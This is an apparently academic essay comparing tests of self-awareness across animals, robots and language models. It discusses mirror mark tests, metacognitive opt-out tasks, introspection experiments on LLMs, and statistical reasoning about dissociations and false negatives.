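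The researchers had already moved Nao's arm by hand to places on its face, so that a network could learn which arm position matched each place in the mirror. They had also assumed that the face in the mirror was the robot's own, which is the step that matters most here. Nao would presumably also reach for its own face if it saw a marked robot of the same model through a window.

Other robot mirror tests have similar gaps. *BrainCog* (2022) describes a test in which three identical robots moved their arms at random in front of a mirror, and each had to find its own image by comparing the movement it predicted with the movements it saw. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that such studies typically simplify the test or give the robot a lot of prior knowledge.

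Robots that have not been prepared for mirrors can perform badly around them. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five recent robot controllers on eight simulated object-handling tasks. Without mirrors, the controllers succeeded 61 to 73 per cent of the time. Mirrors reduced their success rates by an average of 11 to 57 percentage points, with the smallest drop for a language model, GPT-6 Astra. Some robots reached for the reflections of objects, much as the patient TH did. Plain panels of the same shape reduced success far less. With two panels in place, one controller failed only with mirrors in 42 of 120 cases, and only with plain panels in three. The results show that a robot can be fairly good at handling objects without understanding that a mirror image is not another object, though the study did not test self-recognition.

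### What a known mechanism shows

The robot Nico can pick out its reflection even though it has no concept of its own mind. This weakens Gallup's inference from mirror self-recognition to a self-concept. Gold and Scassellati go further and suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

A robot that succeeds using a simple mechanism shows only that the mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, not that any animal uses it. Anderson and Gallup raised this objection to earlier robot studies, arguing that a program can simulate some features of self-recognition without working in anything like the same way. Lanillos and colleagues largely accept this, and add that robots could not yet pass the original test as animals do.

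Some evidence also suggests that animals recognise themselves differently from robots such as Nico. Nico needed four minutes of learning, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees took two or three days. Gold and Scassellati suggest that animals may learn more complicated models, which would take longer. Cleaner wrasses respond to photographs of themselves, which a robot that relies only on matching movements could not do. Macaques can pick out a cursor that moves as their hand does but fail mirror tests without training, which suggests that matching movements is not enough to pass.

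Nico's program automatically compares every moving object with a model labelled "self". Macaques may be able to make the same comparison but fail the mirror test because they never apply it to the animal in the mirror. Kinaesthetic-visual matching is therefore enough for Nico only because its program already includes "this is me" as a possible answer. Boyle thinks monkeys lack a similar capacity, and the robot experiments can't show how an animal might acquire it.

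The robots are more useful as a source of predictions. If a chimpanzee relies on matching movements, as Nico does, it should have trouble recognising itself on a video screen that shows its movements a few seconds late. If it relies on how its face looks, as Nao does, the delay should matter much less.

### Uncertainty and other agents

| Robot | Measure of uncertainty about itself | Model of other agents |
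|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Disagreement among candidate body models | None |
| Columbia arms | None, though they detect prediction errors | None |
| Nico | Probability that an object is itself | Infers whether the other is acting |
| Lanillos's robot | Probability that it is seeing itself | None |
| Nao | Usual variation in how its face looks | None |
| Humanoid, 2026 | Only a score for how well each outline fits | None |

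Only Nico had a model of other agents, a very simple one. It applied what it had learned about its own movements to people, inferring the activity of their "motors", which it could not observe. This is a small-scale version of Gallup's idea that an animal uses its own experience to understand others. But Nico inferred only whether a person was acting, not what the person saw or wanted. The 2026 humanoid could tell itself from another body without representing what the other was doing. Its designers describe this ability as only a foundation for theory of mind.

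Most of the robots' measures of uncertainty are not metacognition either. Nao's program allows for variation in the robot's appearance but doesn't estimate whether its own judgement is right. Lanillos's robot comes a little closer to metacognition, because it keeps waving until it has enough evidence to decide.

The four-legged robot is the best candidate for metacognition. It chose movements to settle disagreements among its own models, and over 30 runs, disagreement correlated with error (r = 0.43). It therefore used a signal of its own likely inaccuracy to seek information. But it never had the option of declining a task, as macaques do in uncertainty tests. Engineers could give a robot arm several self-models and let it refuse any movement on which the models disagreed. If the refused movements were the ones most likely to end in a collision, the arm would meet Hampton's criteria for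 metacognition, whether or not it could recognise itself in a mirror.

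## Language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. Its developers usually then train it further to answer people as a helpful assistant. Unlike robot arms, language models have been given tests in which they can decline questions they would probably get wrong, and some show a little metacognition on these tests. Some can also tell when researchers have interfered with their internal workings, or describe their own habits without having been told about them. But in one game, models that kept track of what a teammate had missed did not realise that they might have missed something themselves.

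A language model's statements about itself are poor evidence of self-awareness. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites Long's 2023 point that models learn to reproduce text from sources such as the internet, not to describe themselves accurately. Unlike a macaque, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of doubt and can imitate them.

### Passing a question to a teammate

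*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out tests used on animals to language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question about science or general facts and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. Each model had already answered the same questions without a teammate, so Ackerman could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong.

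The simplest explanation for success is that a model passes on questions that would look hard to anybody. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, length and similar features and, for some models, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. When Ackerman measured confidence by the probabilities a model had given to the possible answers, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

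Response competition doesn't seem to explain this, because models could also succeed when they had to output only the decision to answer or delegate. But they made poor use of any internal signal they had. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever got a better team score than the stronger of the two players would have got alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

These controls cover only the signs of difficulty that Ackerman measured. A more convincing control would have a second model with similar knowledge predict which questions the first will get wrong. If its predictions were as good as the first model's own choices, the first model would not need special access to its own confidence to make those choices.

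### Predicting their own answers

In Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, a model was given a question it had already answered. Ackerman told it, not always truthfully, that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one without showing it the first. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have answered and then give a different answer. In a comparison version, Ackerman told the model only that its response had been lost.

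Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman checked whether simpler strategies, such as guessing, choosing implausible answers or adding random noise, could explain the results of 12 models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in ways that none of these strategies explained. The models that did well on this task were not always the ones that did well at delegating. Ackerman suggests that sensing one's confidence and anticipating one's answer are separate skills, as when a person is sure she knows a word but can't recall it.

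Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models on tasks about their own behaviour and had other models attempt the same tasks as a control. Each model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, predict which option it would choose after reasoning at length about an ethical dilemma, work out which version of a question had produced its reply, and write clues that would lead a fresh copy of itself to a secret word. On average, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021), so general knowledge of how language models behave does not fully explain their performance.

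However, a model could predict its own reply by starting to work it out and using the result, and a close copy could do the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a supporting study by Song and colleagues, which found that models predict similar models well and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no greater than expected, given that it is most similar to itself. A person could also predict an identical twin's choices quite well by asking what she would choose herself.

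### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried to avoid this problem by changing a model's internal state. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations in a series of layers. Lindsey recorded the activations that followed a request to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

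Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. The ordinary Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the intrusion before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own reply. Planting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. The model read the same text whether or not Lindsey had planted a concept, so imitation of human descriptions of strange thoughts can't explain these results.

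Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose that the models merely detect that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. They could not test the Claude models, so they used two that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. Both showed Lindsey's basic result, but they often classed the odd prompts as planted thoughts too. When the researchers let the models answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

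This is a good objection to the claim that the models inspect their own activations, but a weaker one to the claim that they have any access to their internal states, because a person can notice that she feels ill without knowing whether she caught a virus or ate something bad. Lindsey also found that Claude models could name a planted word while correctly copying the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply mistake the word for part of the text. But nobody has yet given the Claude models Singh and colleagues' three-way test.

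Noticing a concept and naming it seem to be different abilities. Singh and colleagues cite *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), in which Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the two abilities to largely separate mechanisms in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress others that would normally produce the answer "No". Different features in later layers are mainly responsible for naming the concept.

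In the same study, the results depended heavily on training. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported a planted thought on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been planted. The finished version gave no false alarms but, at one strength, detected only 10.8 per cent of planted concepts. When the researchers removed its learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8 per cent, with false alarms on 7.3 per cent of control trials. Some of the finished version's failures were therefore probably false negatives, because its training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

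Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the target, so that the target no longer followed the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. Those experiments are therefore not good evidence that a model can read its own activations.

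### Describing habits nobody described

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways, such as preferring risky choices, and then asked them about their behavior. Lindsey reports that the models described themselves as risk-seeking. In a later experiment, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to choose according to randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could state these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices.

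General knowledge about language models can't explain the random-weights result. A simpler explanation for the risk experiment is that the training strengthened one tendency, which affects both the model's choices and its choice of words. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They produced such self-descriptions with a very small change to a model, and reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single pattern to its activations. The ability was specific to each kind of task, so a model that describes one habit correctly may not be able to describe another.

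Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking the trained model to describe other people and other AI systems. If it called everyone risk-seeking, its accurate answer about itself would be weak evidence that it knew itself. Even a model that passed this control might only have stored a fact about itself during training, as Singh and colleagues note of Plunkett's results. The amnesic patient D.B. similarly knew his own character without recalling anything he had done. A stored fact of this kind is still self-knowledge, but the model could report it without monitoring what it is doing at the time.

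### Recognising their own words

Recognising its own text seems to be the closest a language model could come to mirror self-recognition. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a model must judge whether it is more likely to have written a passage or its continuation. Some earlier studies reported success on similar tests, but *Know Thyself?* (2025) concludes that AI systems are incapable of self-recognition.

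If a model picked out its own text, the result would be hard to interpret. A model tends to produce text that is predictable to it, so it could choose the more predictable passage without connecting it to itself. Dogs can likewise tell their own smell from other dogs', but no one has shown that they know it is theirs. A suitable control would use another writer's text that is equally predictable to the model. Researchers would also have to rule out that the model just picks whichever passage sounds more like an AI assistant.

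Lindsey's test of intended and unintended words has better controls. The model reads a sentence and is told to give the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher replaces its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that word, the model usually says it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often when Lindsey had added the internal pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence. It sometimes made up a reason for choosing the word.

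Planting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, nor did planting the right one after the answer. The model therefore seems to compare the word with something it computed earlier, much as people are thought to compare a movement with the one they intended. But the planted pattern may also have made "bread" seem relevant to the sentence, and so a sensible reply. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

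### A teammate's ignorance and one's own

Early tests of mental-state attribution in language models used false-belief stories like those given to children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski, who used 40 new stories so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman found that small changes could mislead GPT-3.5. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a character who hasn't opened it should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still said the character believed it held chocolate, apparently because it was following the pattern of a familiar story.

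*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) required models to act on what others knew. In a text game, players enter and leave a room while others put objects into containers or move them. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. It can tell a player something or ask for information, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing. If its teammate has to answer and has missed a change, the model should tell the teammate. If the model has to answer and it left while others were still in the room, it should ask.

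Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did well throughout. Among models that had to choose at once, without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 failed every part of the game. Some newer ones matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance when the question was whether they themselves were out of date. Ackerman then gave some of the better models two easier versions, one that listed what each player knew and another that only asked about it:

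| Average score without written reasoning (chance is 50 per cent) | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an action | 53.2 | 89.3 |
| Chooses an action, with everyone's knowledge listed | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Answers a question about who knows | 61.5 | 95.0 |

The list shows that most of these models understood the rules and could act on their own ignorance once told of it. Their success with teammates is also unlikely to come from imitating familiar stories, because accuracy fell when they had to follow more changes in what the players knew, but did not fall consistently when the story only contained more irrelevant events. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each scored exactly 50 per cent on choosing whether to ask for themselves, the same score they would have got by always passing.

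This apparent dissociation between understanding others and understanding oneself may reflect a difference between the two halves of the game. The story describes any change that the teammate missed, but not what may have changed while the player was outside, because the player couldn't see it. The model therefore has to realise that something might have happened during a pause. For a fairer comparison, researchers could describe a teammate leaving a room with others still inside, mention no further changes, and ask whether the teammate can be certain of what is there now. If models failed this too, their difficulty would be with events the story doesn't describe, rather than with understanding themselves.

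Models did much better with written reasoning, and the best were then nearly perfect on every part of the game, including the part about their own knowledge. Models whose reasoning referred to the player as "I" tended to do better on that part than those that wrote "you", though very heavy use of "I" often accompanied repeated claims to know the answer. Ackerman does not claim that models can never represent their own ignorance without writing it out, and newer models may do better.

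### What could stand in for a body?

A language model runs on chips in a data centre, but it ordinarily gets no sensations from them and can't move them. It may know a good deal about its own design, but *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that it could have learned such facts from its training data, like any other facts. Learning them this way doesn't give the model a sense of its body, just as reading how much an average liver weighs doesn't give a person a better sense of hers.

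The same paper distinguishes these facts from self-locating knowledge. An AI system may know that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't know it is one of them. Self-locating knowledge is close to the thought "that's me" that Boyle thinks monkeys lack, and it doesn't require a body.

Li and colleagues test what they call the minimal self by asking a model which of two plans it could carry out. In one example, the plans are to persuade someone with thoughtful replies or with charm, wit and beauty. The models did far better than chance, but the researchers suspect that safety training and developers' instructions helped, since these may have taught models to deny having human traits. A more informative test would remove one of a model's tools without telling it, then check whether it changed its plans after a first failed attempt.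 This would be like making an animal wear something bulky and watching which gaps it tries to pass through.

A model's own outputs are a better counterpart to a body than its context, the text it is working on, because other people may have written most of the context. The model controls its outputs and then reads them, so it can compare what it produced with what it was about to produce. An infant discovers her foot partly through a similar match between moving it and feeling it move. Lindsey's test with the unrelated word is therefore a fair counterpart to tests of agency, such as the one in which macaques picked out the cursor they controlled.

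In other ways, though, a model's outputs are not much like a body. A model feels nothing when someone edits a sentence it has written, and the sentence doesn't limit where the model can go or what it can reach. A model that distinguished its own words from words someone else inserted would show one part of bodily self-awareness, the sense of agency. Lacking the other parts should not count as failing a test, because the model has no body to be unaware of. A language model that controls a robot has something closer to a body, but the mirror experiments with GPT-6 Astra did not test self-recognition.

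### Do the scores rise together?

If all these abilities depended on one capacity, models that did well on one test should do well on the others. Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 15 functions, covering metacognition, self-awareness, social understanding and awareness of their situation. The correlations between functions ranged from -0.70 to 0.91. Three functions correlated negatively with most of the others. To test these three, the researchers had each model list the facts it had used to solve a problem, rate its own metacognition on a questionnaire, and answer questions such as what its favourite ice cream was, where it had to give the same answer each time.

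The researchers also list each model's scores on the 11 functions that they gave to people. In these scores, models that were better at judging whether they knew an answer also tended to do better on social tests (r = 0.74). But this ability correlated only weakly with the combined metacognition score (r = 0.15), even though it is a form of metacognition.

How the researchers scored the tests could explain this odd result. On the test of judging what it knows, a model gets a point if it answers correctly and reports that it knows the answer, or answers wrongly and reports that it doesn't. A model that always reported knowing would therefore score the percentage of questions it got right, so a more knowledgeable model can score higher without monitoring its own knowledge. One of the metacognition tests instead compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A model that gave its average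 accuracy as its confidence on every question would score perfectly without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) similarly warns that overconfidence, guessing and simple rules about difficulty can distort measures of agreement between accuracy and self-report.

Shared general ability could produce positive correlations even between sound tests. A larger or better-trained model usually knows more facts, follows instructions more reliably and reasons better, all of which help on almost any test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard tests and found that one general factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in their scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90 per cent across 19 models and five tests. *Quantifying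 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests. Two tests of self-awareness could easily correlate at 0.7 for the same reason, even if neither measured anything about a self.

Low correlations are harder to attribute to general ability, but they don't prove that the capacities are separate either. In Ackerman's game, when models could not write out their reasoning, their scores on the part about their own knowledge correlated with none of the other parts. But no model did notably better than chance on that part, so the differences between models may have been mostly noise or a preference for one action. When models could write out their reasoning, some succeeded on that part, and it was much less distinct from the others. Naphade and colleagues also found that success on one of their tasks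 did not reliably carry over to the others, but nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, which leaves little room for a correlation.

Experiments within a single model avoid the problem that models differ in general ability. Researchers could disable the features that Gemma3-27B uses to detect planted concepts, check that it still answered ordinary questions as well as before, and test whether it passed the right questions to a teammate.

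## Separate capacities or unequal tests

Macaques skip memory tests that they would fail but ignore a mark on their own faces when they look in a mirror. Ravens guard their food from a rival they can't see but fail the mark test. Some language models keep better track of what a teammate has missed than of what they have missed themselves. In each case, the two tests may measure separate capacities, or one test may just be poorly suited to the subject.

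### Why a pass and a failure prove little

Two tests of self-awareness usually differ in more than the capacity they test. Apes at Arnhem got corn, seeds or biscuits for keeping their weight off the lid of a box, but nothing for looking into a mirror. Vanhooland and colleagues suggest that the box test may detect self-awareness better partly because of the food. An ape that recognized its reflection had little reason to show it unless it had an abscess to inspect, as Erika did.

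The mark test also requires good sight, and other tests require a tame animal. The elephants that stepped off the mat had to hand a stick to a person when asked. A wild elephant that ignored the request would fail regardless of how well it understood its body.

The failed test may also just be harder. Davies uses the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of an imagined patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude that the brain has separate systems for reading the two.

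Small samples add to the problem. *Beyond the null* cites a review in which only 10 to 20 per cent of animal-behaviour studies had more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Yet researchers often write as if a failure to find a difference meant that there was none. In *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023) examined 283 articles that reported a statistically non-significant result. Of the 44 titles that mentioned such a result, 37 presented it as the absence of an effect. Researchers surveyed for *The hidden side of animal cognition research* often remarked that negative results are hard to interpret because an animal can fail for many reasons.

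### What a double dissociation adds

Neuropsychologists prefer double dissociations because they are much harder to explain by a difference in test difficulty. Davies gives a famous example from memory research. In the 1960s, the leading theory was that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After surgery removed parts of both temporal lobes, a patient called HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the theory, because long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more.

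Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. If short-term memory were the only way into long-term memory, KF should not have been able to learn the pairs. When Warrington first told Shallice about KF, he said the pattern was theoretically impossible.

To test whether two capacities are separate, Shallice recommends comparing patients with each other on each test. If patient A does better than patient B on one test and worse on the other, different amounts of a single resource can't explain the results, provided that having more of the resource never makes anyone do worse. Comparing each patient's own scores across the two tests is not enough, because patients who have lost different amounts of a single resource can show opposite profiles, even though the one with the greater loss will do worse than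 the other on both tests.

Even when two species show opposite results on two tests, the tests may not measure separate capacities. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This is a double dissociation, but people don't have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. The two processes share nearly everything and differ in some small chemical detail. Two species with opposite results might likewise share most of what self-awareness requires and differ only in whether they care about spots on their bodies.

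Back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation. In another of Chater's examples, picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write on the blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Macaques may have a back-up of this kind, since in one experiment they judged their performance by their reaction times only after researchers had disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex.

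Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic a double dissociation if it helps with one task and hinders another. Suppose that a strong interest in rivals helps an animal on social tests but makes it treat its reflection as a rival. A species with a strong interest would pass the social tests and fail the mirror test, and a species with a weak interest would do the reverse, although the two differed in only one trait.

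Dunn and Kirsner propose looking instead for a reversed association, in which two scores rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Here is an invented example:

| Group of monkeys | Mirror score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 | 40 |
| Adult | 40 | 60 |
| Adult, raised with a mirror but no companions | 60 | 50 |

Both scores rise from the first group to the second. The mirror score rises again from the second group to the third, but the social score falls. A single process can't produce both patterns if its effect on each score always goes in the same direction.

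However, two processes need not be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij show this algebraically in *Beyond Existence*. Suppose the level of one process is *p* and the level of the other is −*p*², so that the first completely determines the second. A task that depends on their sum has a score of *p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task always rises with *p*, the two scores rise together below 0.5 and move in opposite directions above it, which is a reversed association. Yet an animal could not have one of these two processes without the other.

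### From patients to species

This reasoning is weaker when the subjects are different species, because a test may be harder for one species than for another. Suppose two tests depend on a single capacity. A monkey needs 40 units of it to pass a mirror test and 60 to pass a betting test, while a bird needs 60 for the mirror test and 40 for the betting test. If each has 50 units, the monkey will pass only the mirror test and the bird only the betting test. Their results cross over as Shallice requires, although both animals have the same amount of the same capacity.

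Evolution, unlike an injury, can also add new parts to a mind. A cleaner wrasse might pass the mark test using a mechanism for dealing with parasites, one that no ape has. Its success and a chimpanzee's would then be evidence of different capacities.

Neuropsychologists can give a patient's test to healthy people, and if nearly all of them pass, the test evidently works for people who have the ability. But researchers have no group of untrained macaques already known to recognise themselves, so they can't measure how often macaques with that ability would fail a test of it.

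### The case that most failures are false negatives

Kohda and colleagues think many species that fail the mark test do recognise themselves. Even among great apes, elephants and magpies, they point out, only about 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass. They consider it irrational to conclude that the rest lack self-awareness, since an animal may not be curious or sensitive enough to investigate a mark. Nearly all researchers have used marks that mean nothing to the animal, and cleaner wrasses scrape at brown marks but not at blue or green ones.

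Kohda and colleagues also doubt that self-recognition would appear in a few scattered species for no clear ecological reason. They suggest that fish, birds and mammals inherited self-awareness from a common ancestor, and that most failures are due to the test. Their proposal would explain why a small fish passes, but it depends heavily on the cleaner wrasse result being correct.

Some animals, such as pigs, sea lions and African grey parrots, fail the mark test but use mirrors to get information. They stop attacking their reflections, or at least avoid being distracted by them, and some make movements that seem to test whether the reflection copies them. In their boldest argument, Kohda and colleagues propose that an animal learns to use a mirror only after it has recognised itself.

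Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that the marmosets marked with chocolate are a problem for this proposal. The marmosets could use a mirror to get hidden food, and the chocolate was certainly relevant to them, but when they saw it on their reflections, they tried to eat it off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues find it odd that a marmoset would approach a stranger to eat off its head, and note that nobody had first trained the marmosets to eat chocolate off parts of their bodies they could see. But they concede that using a mirror may not require self-recognition.

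The argument from pass rates is better, although it applies mainly to individuals. If a third of chimpanzees pass, a chimpanzee that fails may well have the ability. But if no member of a species ever passes, we need some reason to think the test is unfair to all of them.

### The case that most passes are false positives

Gallup and Anderson accept mark-test results only from humans and some great apes, and think most other claims have a simpler explanation. An animal may feel the mark, as the macaques with acrylic blocks on their skulls probably could, or it may touch the marked place just as often without a mirror.

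Some positive results have also failed to replicate. Anderson and Gallup describe a study in which cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, reportedly recognised themselves in a mirror after researchers put conspicuous marks on their heads. A later attempt to replicate this found no sign that the tamarins used a mirror to inspect themselves.

Anderson and Gallup also warn against treating any unusual response to a mirror as recognition. Capuchins can distinguish live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, so they notice that the image moves when they do, but they showed no explicit sign of recognising themselves. A reflection behaves unlike any real monkey, so an animal may respond to it differently without knowing that the reflection is its own.

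This is a good reason to demand controls and replications. But Anderson and Gallup are less strict about failures. They treat the many unsuccessful attempts with monkeys as evidence of a real divide between monkeys and great apes, although something those attempts had in common could have prevented the monkeys from passing. The mark test can easily produce both false passes and false failures, so if one side is right about some species, the other may still be right about the rest.

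### How much do ten failures show?

Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a species has the capacity for self-recognition, and then ten of its members take the mark test and all fail. We estimate from Kohda and colleagues' figures that about 35 per cent of capable animals pass, so each capable animal has about a 65 per cent chance of failing. We also assume that animals without the capacity always fail.

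1. If the species has the capacity, the chance that all ten fail is 0.65 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 0.013, or 1.3 per cent.
2. If the species lacks the capacity, the chance that all ten fail is 100 per cent.
3. The chance that the species has the capacity, given ten failures, is (0.5 × 0.013) ÷ (0.5 × 0.013 + 0.5 × 1), or about 1 per cent.

This result depends on the first step's assumption that each animal fails independently of the others. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that some obstacle, such as a mark that means nothing to the animals, stops every member of the species from passing. The chance that ten capable animals all fail is then 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.013), or about 0.41. Putting this into the third step gives 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or about 29 per cent.

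| Animals that take the test and fail | Chance of the capacity, no shared obstacle | Chance of the capacity, 40 per cent chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 29% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 29% |

Testing another 90 animals hardly helps if they all face the same obstacle. Researchers would learn more by changing the test.

Neither figure is precise. The 35 per cent comes from all the animals tested in species that pass, and some of those animals may lack the capacity. If so, capable animals pass more than 35 per cent of the time, and ten independent failures are even stronger evidence.

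The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration. Many researchers would have chosen a much lower one for macaques, whose hands and eyesight suit the test. But if the trained macaques in Shanghai really recognised themselves, untrained macaques faced a shared obstacle.

We can do a similar calculation for passes by supposing that 5 per cent of animals without the capacity pass by accident. The chance of exactly one pass among ten animals is then 32 per cent if the species lacks the capacity and 7 per cent if it has it. On these figures, the single pass among ten Clark's nutcrackers is evidence against the capacity. The two passes among the first five magpies are evidence for it, because the chance of that result is 34 per cent with the capacity and 2 per cent without it. But several birds could pass falsely because of a shared flaw in the test, such as marks that the birds can feel.

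### Unequal training

Macaques usually get far more preparation for uncertainty tests than for mirror tests. The six monkeys that Templer and colleagues tested on the order of pictures had about two years of experience with computer tests, probably thousands of trials. They had already taken part in metacognition experiments and learned the order task. Before the new experiment, they also had to decline the hardest tests in a simpler memory task much more often than the easiest, to show that they still used the decline option properly.

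Gallup's first macaques had at most 21 days with a mirror. Some later macaques had years, so a lack of time can't explain every failure. But nobody taught those monkeys how a mirror works or rewarded them for using it correctly. A macaque that never touched the button for declining a metacognition test would probably get more training, while one that never used a mirror to groom itself would count as a failure.

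Gallup worries that training can let an animal pass a test without understanding, and the same worry applies to uncertainty tests. Researchers address it in those tests by teaching monkeys what the buttons do and then testing them with new pictures. The second Shanghai mirror experiment was similar in that its training never involved the monkeys' faces. If we accept trained monkeys' performance as evidence of metacognition, training alone is not a reason to reject it as evidence of self-recognition.

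### What a fair comparison would need

To compare self-recognition with uncertainty monitoring fairly, researchers should give the same macaques similar amounts of rewarded practice with a mirror and with a decline button. The practice should teach them how each works, but not the response that counts as a pass. Using the same animals for both tests also prevents differences in age, rearing or tameness between groups from being mistaken for a dissociation.

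The mark should be something a macaque normally removes, such as a sticky seed in its fur, as long as the animal can't feel it. Researchers should first check that the monkey removes such a mark from its arm, a step missing from the marmoset study. The rewards should also be similar across tests, since a monkey may work harder to get food than to clean its face.

Each capacity also needs at least two tests that could fail for different reasons. For self-recognition, researchers could use a mark test and a test in which a monkey chooses between live video of itself and of another monkey making similar movements. Suppose each test has its own 40 per cent chance of an obstacle and the results are otherwise independent. If ten animals fail both tests, the chance that the species has the capacity falls to about 14 per cent, from 29 per cent after the mark test alone. Testing 90 more animals on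 only the mark test would leave it at about 29 per cent.

The tests should be easy enough that some animals pass and hard enough that some fail, unlike the box at Arnhem.

A non-significant correlation is also not enough to show that two abilities are unrelated. Farrar and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a relationship would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. The comparison at Arnhem had 21 animals, but if the true correlation were zero, a test would need about 90 for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

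## One capacity, ordered levels or a cluster

Fairer tests would show which mismatches are real, but not how the kinds of self-awareness are related. These kinds may be one capacity, a series of levels, a cluster or a set of unrelated abilities. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of results.

### The argument against one capacity

The case against a single capacity goes as follows:

1. If self-awareness is one capacity, valid and fair tests of it will agree.
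2. The mirror, uncertainty, body and social tests are valid and fair.
3. These tests disagree.
4. Therefore self-awareness is not one capacity.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who believes in one capacity has to reject a premise.

Tests of one capacity will agree only if they all demand the same amount of it. Otherwise an animal with a middling amount will pass just the easier ones. Each test might also require something beyond a shared core of self-awareness. The Shanghai experiments suggest that a macaque might have this core and fail the mark test only because it doesn't understand mirrors.

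It is hard to say what the core is. A mark test requires some understanding of mirrors, an uncertainty test requires memory, and a test with a peephole requires some grasp of what others can see. Once we subtract everything that only one test requires, there may be very little left. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, describe a minimal self-consciousness that might be this core, in which an animal registers whether a change in what it senses comes from its own movement or from the world. They think any complex animal that moves around needs this. But if nearly every animal has the core, it can't explain why some pass a test and others fail.

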